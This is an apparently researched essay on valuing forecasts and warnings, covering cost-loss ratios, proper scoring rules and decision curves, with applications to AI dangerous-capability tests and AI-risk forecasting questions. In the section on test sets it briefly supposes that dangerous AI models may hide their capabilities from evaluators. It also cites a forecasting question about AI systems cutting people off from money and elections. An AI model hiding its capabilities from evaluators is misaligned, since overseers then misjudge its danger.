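V = H − F × a(1 − s) / [s(1 − a)]

As a rises, precautions become more expensive relative to the loss, each false alarm hurts more, and V falls. When a is below s, a user without warnings always acts, and the formula becomes

V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × s(1 − a) / [a(1 − s)]

Here V falls as a gets smaller, because a missed event costs more relative to the precaution. V is therefore highest when a equals s, where both fractions are 1 and V equals H − F. Always acting and never acting then cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help the user choose between them and the warnings can add the most.

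For Finley, H is 54.9% and F is 2.6%, so V peaks at 0.523 for users with a C/L of 1.8%. The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed H − F as a score in November 1884, deriving it without reference to costs, and got the same 0.523. He also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth. Gilbert's measure gives 0.216 for the same table, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle's gives 0.142.

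### Who gains from a warning

Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's warnings and 0.85% of his forecasts of no tornado. A user with an action threshold between these two figures should act only after a warning. Someone with a threshold of 0.5% should take precautions even when Finley forecasts no tornado, and someone with a threshold of 40% should do nothing even when he forecasts one. His forecasts don't change what either of them should do, so V is positive only for thresholds between 0.85% and 28%.

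| C/L | V of Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.69 |
| 1% | 0.15 |
| 1.8% | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | −0.39 |

The negative values apply only to people who follow the forecasts whatever their C/L. Anyone who knows their C/L can ignore the forecasts and get a V of zero.

A yes-or-no warning is useful to you only if your threshold for acting lies between how often the event follows an all-clear and how often it follows a warning.

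The pooled table doesn't show how much Finley's accuracy varied by month. In March only 6 of his 43 warnings were right, but in April 11 of 25 were. A user with a C/L of 20% would have lost money by following the March warnings and saved money by following the April ones. Finley also considered his more than 800 reporting stations too few to cover the districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct warnings of tornadoes that nobody reported.

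V is also a share, not an amount. Two users with a C/L of 10% get the same V from the same forecasts, even if one stands to lose $10,000 and the other $10 million.

### One forecast system, many users

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, calculated V for forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The forecasts predicted, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day, and covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a C/L of about 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. These limits imply that it rained about 20% of the time when the forecast was dry and about 60% when it was rain.

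ECMWF also produces ensemble forecasts by running its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. It uses the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain, and each user can choose the probability at which to act. Every user gained more from the ensemble than from the single forecast, and the ensemble was useful over a much wider range of C/L.

Users get this benefit only if they choose the right threshold. *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an earlier article by Richardson, looked at six-day forecasts of unusually warm weather over Europe. A user with a C/L of 0.1 got 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting whenever the probability reached 10%, but got no value by waiting for a probability above 50%. An agency that turns its probabilities into a yes or no at 50% chooses the threshold for all its users, many of whom would have chosen a different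 one.

A larger ensemble mainly helps users with low thresholds. With only ten runs, the lowest probability above zero is 10%, which is too coarse for someone who should act at 2%. In an idealised study, Richardson found that going from 10 runs to 50 helped users generally, and that for rarer events, going beyond 50 mainly helped users with a low C/L.

Low values of C/L may well be common. Richardson lists published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An average over all possible values of C/L gives a lot of weight to values that may apply to very few users.

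Researchers now use V to judge AI weather models too, as in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). Ensembles have an advantage with these models as well. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), single one-day-ahead forecasts of unusual warmth had value for C/L between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.71.

### When the more accurate forecast is worth less

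Users weigh misses and false alarms differently, so which of two warning systems is better can depend on the user. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, compared ECMWF's physics-based model with its AI model. In some cities in Southern Europe, the physics-based model caught more of the extreme events and was better when protection was cheap relative to the loss. The AI model had a lower false alarm rate and was better when protection cost more. Conclusions based on value often differed substantially from those based on meteorological skill alone.

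According to Devdiscourse's news summary, *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, the study used five-day forecasts of extreme temperature and wind for six Southern European and six Asian cities. For temperature, the AI model often had the higher value in Bangkok and Mumbai, while the physics-based model did better in Rome and Athens.

Olivetti and colleagues also allow some misses to do more harm than others. If two heatwaves come close together, the second may do more damage because hospitals are already full. They add a penalty for repeated misses and another for repeated false alarms, which may erode the public's trust in the forecaster. In some cases, wind forecasts had little or no value once the penalties rose steeply. The size of each penalty is an assumption, so a ranking that depends on it needs to be checked with several penalty sizes.

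Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found a similar reversal with probability forecasts. They compared an AI weather model with ECMWF's ensemble on European temperatures in 2021. The two had similar standard scores for forecasts fifteen days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Using the AI model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, but raised costs by up to 11% for crops that die in mild cold. These costs are invented, because they couldn't find any weather-related decision with a written cost function.

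### Reading a pass/fail capability test

A company can calculate V for a dangerous-capability evaluation in the same way. Suppose the evaluators in the earlier invented test of 1,000 models (the "broad test") could instead use a stricter standard for warnings, which produces fewer hits but far fewer false alarms.

| | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 dangerous models) | 16 | 10 |
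| False alarms (of 980 harmless models) | 98 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| V at C/L of 2% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| V at C/L of 5% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| V at C/L of 10% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| V at C/L of 20% | −0.43 | 0.38 |

In the earlier threshold example, safeguards prevented a loss of $5 billion a year if the model was dangerous. If the safeguards cost $100 million, C/L is 2%. Without a test, the company's average expense is $100 million per model, whether it always adds safeguards or never does. Following the broad test reduces this to $31.4 million, with $11.4 million for safeguards and $20 million for missed dangers. A perfect test would reduce it to $2 million. The strict test misses half the dangerous models, so it only reduces the expense to $52 million.

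If the safeguards cost $1 billion, C/L is 20%. Following the broad test would then cost an average of $134 million per model, more than the $100 million average from never adding safeguards. Following the strict test would average $70 million. So the company with expensive safeguards should use the strict test and the company with cheap ones should use the broad test, even though the strict test is more accurate in both cases. These figures leave out the price of the test, which matters when deciding whether to run it.

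Evaluators who publish only "pass" or "fail" have to pick one standard for both companies. If they publish the scores behind the verdict, each company can set its own cut-off, much as users of an ensemble forecast do.

For real AI models, all four inputs are uncertain. The cost-loss ratio depends on estimates like Righetti's, which span a factor of a hundred. Evaluators can't work out the hit rate or the false alarm rate from a report that one model passed. They need a set of models whose abilities they already know from stronger evidence, such as an uplift trial.

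Evaluators could build such a set on purpose, but it would probably be small. If a test flagged four out of five models known to be dangerous, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would run from 28% to 99%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the test's highest possible V could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.89. The measured hit rate would also be too high if the known dangerous models were unusually easy to catch, for example because they did not try to hide their capabilities.

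When evaluators choose how many dangerous models to include in a test set, the set can't show the base rate. But whether the test is useful can depend on that rate. The next table keeps the broad test's 80% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, and assumes that the company should act when the probability of danger reaches 2%.

| Base rate | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a pass | What the company should do |
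|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.04% | Never add safeguards |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% | Add them after a warning |
| 20% | 67% | 5% | Always add them |

The test changes the decision only in the middle row. If a fifth of new models are dangerous, a model that passes still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. That is well above the threshold, so a pass doesn't rule out danger, even though the test is as good as before. The base rate will probably rise as models become more capable, so a company that keeps using the same test could move from the middle row to the bottom one without noticing.

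### What false alarms do to trust

The formula for V assumes that people respond to every warning the same way, no matter how many earlier ones were false. If they start ignoring warnings, V falls. For users whose C/L is above the base rate, ignoring a random fifth of the warnings reduces V by a fifth, so Finley's 0.39 would become 0.31.

This could change which test is better. At a C/L of 5%, the broad test is slightly better than the strict one, but 86% of the broad test's warnings are false, compared with 50% of the strict test's. If companies followed every warning from the strict test but ignored more than about 13% of those from the broad test, the strict test would be better.

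Much of the evidence on whether people behave like this comes from tornado warnings in the United States. About three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms, a share called the false alarm ratio, which is different from F. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of severe weather what they had done during it. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county predicted whether they had taken protective action. Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, after allowing for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. Trainor and colleagues note that casualties are only indirect evidence of how people respond.

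Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, about 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. Many county ratios are probably based on few warnings, which would make a modest effect hard to detect.

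Neither survey found that people's beliefs about false alarms matched the actual ratio in their county. This makes the positive result harder to explain, since people are unlikely to react to a ratio they haven't noticed. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn avoids that problem because the researchers controlled the false alarms. Participants received advice on when to salt roads against ice. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions when 68% of the recommendations were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding that lowering the share of false alarms didn't significantly improve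 compliance. It seems reasonable to expect extra false alarms to reduce trust somewhat, but the evidence is too weak to estimate by how much, or to assume that cutting false alarms will restore trust.

Cutting false alarms usually means missing more real events, which can also damage trust. Lim and colleagues describe a study by Ripberger and others in which false alarms and misses both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. A model that counts lost trust as a loss should therefore count it for both kinds of error.

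AI developers may react more strongly to false alarms than the public does. The National Weather Service has no procedure for telling people that a tornado warning was false, and many never find out. A company that delays a release knows what the delay cost and will want to know whether it was necessary. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism about warnings. Evaluators using the broad test could tell companies before they sign up that about six out of seven warnings will be false, and that when safeguards are cheap, acting on every warning still reduces losses overall.

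## Score probability forecasts at the thresholds decision-makers use

Probability forecasts are harder to score than yes-or-no warnings because users can act at different thresholds, and which of two forecasters is better can depend on the threshold.

### Two forecasters

Suppose that 2 of 100 models are dangerous. Forecaster A gives one of the dangerous models a 90% chance of being dangerous and gives the other 99 models 1% each. Forecaster B gives 10% each to 20 models, including both dangerous ones, and 0.1% each to the other 80. Both forecasters are well calibrated, since 1 of the 99 models that A put at 1% is dangerous, as are 2 of the 20 that B put at 10%.

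A has the better Brier score, 0.010 against 0.018. B barely beats the 0.0196 from giving every model 2%. A also has the better log score, 0.057 against 0.066. (The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over all cases. Lower is better.)

The company in the earlier example has a C of $100 million per model and an L of $5 billion, so its C/L is 2%. If it follows A, it protects one model and loses $5 billion on the other dangerous one, for a total cost of $5.1 billion. If it follows B, it protects 20 models for $2 billion and loses nothing more. The total would be $10 billion without a forecast and $200 million with a perfect one, so the relative economic value, V, is 0.50 for A and 0.82 for B.

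| C/L | V of A | V of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 8% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The ranking flips at a C/L of 1/19, or about 5.3%. At any threshold between 1% and 10%, A's users take one precaution and suffer one loss, for a total of C + L. B's users take 20 precautions, for a total of 20C. The two totals are equal when L is 19 times C.

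### Every proper score averages losses over thresholds

A score is proper if forecasters can't expect to improve it by reporting anything other than the probability they actually believe. Some natural-looking scores are not proper, such as the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. Under that score, someone who believed the chance of danger was 2% would expect a penalty of 0.039 for reporting 2% but only 0.020 for reporting 0%, so forecasters would do best to report a 0% chance for every rare danger.

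The Brier score and the log score are both proper, and both are averages of users' losses. To see why, we can imagine one user at every threshold c between 0 and 1, all given the same forecast p. Each user acts if p is above their own c. We measure each user's excess loss, in units of L, relative to their loss with perfect foresight. A user who acts when the event doesn't happen has an excess loss of c. A user who fails to act when it does happen loses 1, but would have spent c on the precaution with perfect foresight, so the excess loss is 1 − c. Everyone else has an excess loss of zero.

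If the event doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below p have wasted money. With equal weight on every threshold, their average excess loss is

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

If the event does happen, the users with thresholds above p have failed to act, and the average excess loss is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

The Brier score for the same forecast is p² in the first case and (1 − p)² in the second, so it is twice the average excess loss over all thresholds.

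Dividing each user's excess loss by c(1 − c) before adding up the losses gives the log score. The integrals become −ln(1 − p) if the event doesn't happen and −ln p if it does. The division gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

Apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of this kind, and the scores differ only in their weights. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) credits this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989), and extends it to forecasts of averages and percentiles. Conversely, any set of weights gives a proper score, as long as none is negative.

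A has the better Brier score because that score gives 80% of its weight to thresholds between 10% and 90%, where A's users catch one dangerous model and B's users catch none. Below 10%, the two forecasters have almost the same average excess loss, so nearly all of A's lead comes from users who wouldn't take a precaution against a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

The log score gives thresholds from 1% to 10% slightly more weight than thresholds from 10% to 50%. The Brier score gives the lower range less than a quarter of the weight it gives the higher one. On the log score, B is well ahead at thresholds below 10%, but A leads by more between 10% and 90%.

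### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram plots the average excess loss at every threshold, with one curve for each forecaster. It can show that the forecasters' ranking reverses between thresholds, which any single average would hide. The curves for A and B have the following heights, in units of L and summed over all 100 models.

| Threshold c | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 98c | 98c |
| 0.1% to 1% | 98c | 18c |
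| 1% to 10% | 1 − c | 18c |
| 10% to 90% | 1 − c | 2(1 − c) |
| Above 90% | 2(1 − c) | 2(1 − c) |

If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and on every proper score. When the curves cross, as these do at 1/19, A does better on some proper scores and B on others. Which forecaster is better then depends on where the users' thresholds are, so it can't be settled by arguing about which score is correct.

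Ehm and colleagues plotted the losses at each threshold for 186 quarters of US recession forecasts. A survey of professional economists had lower losses than a statistical model based on interest rates at every threshold, although the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds. They also plotted ten forecasters from an artificial data set of 21 world events. One forecaster was ahead at every threshold in only three of the 45 possible pairs, so in the other 42 the better forecaster depended on the user's threshold.

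### Decision curves

Doctors face the same problem when they choose between tests for a disease, and medical statisticians have used decision curves to address it since 2006. A decision curve plots a test's net benefit at each threshold c. Net benefit is the share of patients whom the test correctly flags, minus c/(1 − c) times the share it wrongly flags. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests relabelling the axes "benefit" and "preference", because many readers misunderstand the usual labels.

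At a threshold of 2%, A's net benefit is 0.010 and B's is 0.016, so B's forecasts are worth as much as a test that found 1.6 of the 2 dangerous models with no false alarms. At any one threshold, net benefit ranks forecasters in the same order as a Murphy diagram, but users may find net benefit's units easier to picture.

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) used net benefit to criticize the Brier score. They imagined cancer patients, 20% of whom have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly safe, but leaving diseased ones behind is dangerous. One test has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and another has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 50%. The first test has the better Brier score, even though it misses half the cases. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit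 is 0.098, compared with 0.169 for the second test and 0.158 for operating on everyone, so a surgeon who used the first test would do worse than one who operated on everyone without testing.

Some popular alternatives have the same problem. The F1 score, common in machine learning, combines the hit rate with the share of warnings that are right. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) compared four cancer tests. The test with the lowest hit rate had the highest F1 score, but it was the worst of the four for doctors willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer.

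Assel and Vickers also describe a simple way to get a threshold from someone who has never thought in probabilities. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%. An AI company could ask its executives how many models they would protect, at most, to catch one dangerous one. If the answer is 50, the threshold is 2%.

### Scores for a range of thresholds

A company that doesn't know its exact threshold may still be able to rule out most values. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) derive versions of the Brier and log scores that average losses only over a chosen range of thresholds.

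To calculate the bounded Brier score for thresholds between a and b, raise every forecast below a to a and lower every forecast above b to b. Work out the Brier score of these adjusted forecasts. Then subtract the score that a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment, and divide by 2(b − a). The result is the average excess loss in units of L. (The formula in the main text of the paper lacks the 2, which the proof in its appendix includes. The omission doesn't affect rankings.)

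For thresholds between 1% and 5%, A's average excess loss is 0.0097 per model and B's is 0.0054. If L is $5 billion, that is $48.5 million per model for A and $27 million for B, so B is clearly better in this range.

Flores and colleagues tried this on breast cancer. Doctors can give women at high risk a preventive drug, tamoxifen, but guidelines disagree on whether the risk should be above 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They trained one prediction model with a 2% threshold in mind. It had the worst overall Brier score (0.042, compared with 0.026 for the three other models) and the worst overall log score. But at thresholds between 1.66% and 3% it had the lowest losses, about 18% below the others, so anyone choosing by overall scores would have rejected the model that did best in the range doctors use.

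They also repeated Assel and colleagues' comparison using a Brier score limited to thresholds between 5% and 20%. The ranking then matched the ranking by net benefit at 5%, except for operating on everyone, which does badly at 20%. So the objection seems to be to the range of thresholds the Brier score averages over, which a company can change.

The weights within the range also matter. Suppose L is $5 billion and the safeguards could cost anything from $10 million to $1 billion, so the threshold is between 0.2% and 20%. With equal weight on every threshold, A's average excess loss is $44 million per model and B's is $66 million. With the log score's weights, A's is $39 million and B's is $34 million. Equal weighting puts half the weight above 10%, while the log score puts about a sixth there. A company unsure whether its safeguards will cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars should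 probably use the log score's weights, since its uncertainty is about the order of magnitude.

### What machine-learning researchers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for evaluation metrics, and checked only a handful of the results by hand. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 56% at ICML (machine learning) and 61% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) reported accuracy, and 79% at CHIL (health) reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or another proper score that averages over thresholds.

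Scoring by accuracy assumes a threshold of 50%, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A classifies 99 models correctly and B classifies 98, the same number as someone who calls every model safe.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous model gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.91. The higher score happens to belong to the right forecaster for a company with a 2% threshold, but AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If B had forecast 90% and 80% instead of 10% and 0.1%, its AUC would be the same, and the company would have paid to protect all 100 models.

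The statistician David Hand pointed out in 2009 that, even for calibrated forecasts, AUC averages losses over thresholds and weights each threshold by how often the forecaster gives that probability. Two forecasters' AUCs can therefore use different weights, and neither set of weights depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

### What each score rewards a forecaster for saying

Under any proper score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. But scores differ in how much they penalize carelessness and dishonesty, and so in where forecasters have a reason to work hard. The next table gives the average penalty for three mistakes. The scores have different scales, so the useful comparison is within each column.

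| True probability → forecast | Brier score | Log score | Excess loss at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 40% | 0.0100 | 0.0204 | 0 |
| 1% → 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.0141 | 0 |
| 3% → 1.9% | 0.00012 | 0.0028 | 0.0100 |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for forecasting 40% when the true probability is 50% is about 120 times the penalty for forecasting 0.1% when it is 1%. A forecaster paid by Brier score therefore has an incentive to focus on questions near 50% and neglect rare catastrophes. Under the log score, the first penalty is only about 1.5 times the second, so the forecaster also has a reason to find out whether a small risk is 1% or 0.1%.

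If a forecaster gives something a 0% chance and it happens, the log score's penalty is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average, however good the other forecasts were. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts had an infinite log score, although their Brier score was better than that of forecasts from Trinity College Dublin. The paper also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". His objection is persuasive if every user's threshold for acting is above 1%, because none of them would treat 0% and 0.1% differently. It is weaker when the possible loss is so large that some users should act at a probability of one in 10,000.

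A forecaster scored only at a 2% threshold has a strong incentive to put the probability on the correct side of 2%. Measured in the same units, the average penalty for saying 1.9% instead of 3% is about 165 times as large as it would be if all thresholds counted equally. However, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note, such a score gives the same result for all forecasts on the same side of the threshold. It is proper, because an honest forecast is never worse in expectation, but not strictly proper, because many other forecasts do just as well. Someone who believes 30% can say 3% or 99% without any expected penalty, so the score doesn't discourage them from choosing a number to please a developer or attract press coverage.

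This becomes a problem when the threshold changes. Suppose B had said 3% instead of 10% and 0% instead of 0.1%. At a threshold of 2%, B's record would look the same. If the company then found that its safeguards would cost $250 million, its threshold would rise to 5%. It would still protect both dangerous models if B had said 10%, but neither if B had said 3%. A bounded score rewards precision inside its range but has the same weakness outside it.

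Focusing on a few thresholds can change the probabilities that forecasters give. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) studied thunderstorm forecasts for Australia's tropical waters in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists at the Bureau of Meteorology start with automated probabilities and edit them. The bureau also issues outlooks in which thunderstorms are "likely" at 30% or above and "possible" below that. To match these outlooks, the meteorologists often cut higher probabilities to just under 30%. In other cases they raised the probability to exactly 30% so that the public forecast would show a thunderstorm icon.

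The meteorologists' edits to the automated forecasts helped users with thresholds from 30% to 53%, but at thresholds between 22% and 29%, the official forecasts did worse than the automated ones. The official forecasts had the better Brier score, while the automated ones did marginally better on a score that counted only thresholds of 9.5% and 29.5%. The meteorologists had good practical reasons for each edit and weren't trying to game either score, but users with a threshold of 25% still got worse forecasts.

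### Language models and broken trends

The thresholds so far have been probabilities at which someone acts. Forecasting a quantity, such as the number of measles cases, involves another kind of threshold, which is the level the forecaster chooses to ask about. A forecaster who does well at predicting whether there will be more than 100 cases may do badly at predicting whether there will be more than 10,000.

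Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that this choice can reverse the apparent effect of making AI models more capable. They tested 29 language models, ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The models forecast events in simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which empires grow and sometimes collapse. For each quantity, such as an empire's treasury, a model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible level of the quantity.

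They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance, which is positive if more capable models forecast better. It was +0.67 at the shortest range and −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with the ordinary Brier score, it was +0.45. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the reversal, because the correlation was also positive (+0.50) when the researchers took the models' percentile forecasts for quantities that can collapse and scored them at a single level.

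The more capable models were better at spotting a growth trend and more willing to extend it. Their 90th percentiles rose with the trend while their 10th percentiles stayed about the same, so when growth stopped, the upper part of the forecast was far too high. In a test of this explanation with 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed them, the correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 for series that grew linearly before a similar crash, so a crash alone didn't cause the problem.

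The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because the trends had broken, so the cases can't show how often such failures happen. Their measles data are better evidence of that because they cover all 1,339 suitable seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962. The correlation fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such reversal.

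Telling the models what the numbers measured sometimes helped. With COVID-19 it made the correlation positive again, but with hyperinflation it made no difference, even though the models could identify the crises when asked. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

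Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the study, and the result may not hold for later models. It also doesn't show that less capable models are better for every user. On measles, the more capable models' high 90th percentiles were closer to the truth in severe seasons but too high in mild seasons, which were more common. CRPS weights every additional case equally, so large overshoots in mild seasons dominate the score. A hospital that only needs to know whether it could run out of beds might reasonably prefer the more capable models.

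Merrill and colleagues recommend either CRPS or a series of Brier scores at high levels of the quantity being forecast. The series would be more useful to the hospital, which could look at the score at the level where it runs out of beds. Anyone who asks a language model to extend an exponential trend in AI capabilities should score its forecasts in the same way, though the study didn't test such forecasts.

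### Choosing a broad or a narrow score

A broad score makes sense when nobody knows who will use the forecasts. Ehm and colleagues give the example of national weather centres, which serve many communities, and mention cases where users keep their costs confidential. A public tournament on AI risk is similar, since its forecasts might inform a company with a threshold of 2%, an insurer with a threshold of 20% and a journalist with no threshold. The organisers could use the log score or the Brier score to pay forecasters, and publish a Murphy diagram so that users can look up the scores at their own thresholds.

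When a company commissions forecasts for one decision, it usually knows something about its costs, so it can choose forecasters by their losses at the thresholds that matter to it. It should tell them in advance how it will score them. The economist Andrew Patton argues that people who commission forecasts should name the exact scoring rule they will use, and Ehm and colleagues agree that forecasters should know the rule whenever their pay depends on it.

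The company doesn't have to give up precision elsewhere. Any nonnegative weights produce a proper score, so it could put 90% of the weight on thresholds between 1% and 5% and spread the remaining 10% evenly over all thresholds. B would still beat A, with an average excess loss of 0.0058 per model against A's 0.0092. Every threshold would then carry some weight, so a forecaster who believed 30% would again do best by saying 30%. The incentive to be precise outside the main range would be weak, but the company would give up almost nothing to add it.

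Flores and colleagues' bounded scores hold the loss, L, fixed across thresholds and vary only the cost of the precaution. For AI companies, the loss is often the more uncertain of the two. In that case it's simpler to list a few plausible losses and calculate the results in dollars. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $100 million per model and L had three possible values. The table shows how much more each forecaster's users would pay, over all 100 models, than users with perfect foresight.

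| L | Threshold | Excess loss with A | Excess loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 20% | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $5 billion | 2% | $4.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $50 billion | 0.2% | $9.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

If the three losses are equally likely, A's users pay an average of $5.0 billion too much and B's users pay $1.5 billion too much. The company should therefore hire B. A is better in the top row, but choosing the wrong forecaster there costs only $400 million. With only two dangerous models, however, A or B may have been lucky.

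A company can make this comparison only if it has the forecasters' original probabilities. A tournament that publishes only average Brier scores has already chosen how much each threshold counts for every reader. If it publishes each probability with its outcome, a company with a threshold of 2% can rescore the forecasts in a spreadsheet.

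## Choose forecasting questions whose answers could change the decision

Researchers have put far more work into finding accurate forecasters than into choosing questions for them. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to choose questions about AI risk systematically by looking for those whose answers would change people's beliefs the most, but an answer can change a belief a great deal without changing what anyone should do.

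### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for short-term questions whose answers would tell people the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best event, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and went on to later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome.

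Most of these ideas were too vague to score, so a team of writers turned them into 75 precise questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will be keeping large numbers of people from their money, elections, the internet, housing or jobs. Freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year would count.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question to help the researchers draw up a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They did the same for ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions they rated were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p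 = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How the institute measures information

Suppose someone's probability of a harm is p, and an answer would change it to p′. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of the change:

KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

This is how much the person would improve their log score on average by switching from p to p′, if p′ is right. The units are bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

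The institute calculates the divergence for a yes and for a no, then averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. This average is the question's information gain. The institute calls it "value of information", or VOI, though decision theorists usually use that term for how much information improves a decision.

Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so all their information gains are small. To compare people fairly, the institute divides the gain by the most that person could gain, which is what they would get from learning whether the harm will happen. This maximum is the entropy of their belief:

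H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of AI shutting people out of money, elections and so on at 0.5%. If AI did shut people out, their estimate for extinction would rise to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% to be consistent with the other numbers. The information gain is 0.0029 bits, or 25% of the maximum of 0.0114, even though the answer will almost certainly be no.

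The institute also measures how far a question would reduce a disagreement between two people. It defines their disagreement by how much each would gain by adopting the other's probability if the other were right, which is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence. It calculates the disagreement now, after a yes and after a no. It then averages the last two, weighting them by a compromise between the two people's estimates of how likely a yes is, and subtracts this average from the current disagreement to get the expected reduction. The result can be negative because some answers would increase the disagreement.

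### How much weight the ninefold result can bear

The question about AI shutting people out scored 3.55% of the maximum on average, the highest of any question for 2030. Without the superforecaster in the example, it would have scored about 0.5%, and the interview questions for 2030 would have been roughly six times as informative as the popular ones.

The comparison was also biased toward the interview questions. Most of them were shortlisted because they had done well in a first round of ratings, while the researchers picked the platform questions for their popularity. Some of the difference may come from this screening rather than the interviews. The study gives reasonable evidence that searching for informative questions works better than borrowing popular ones, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

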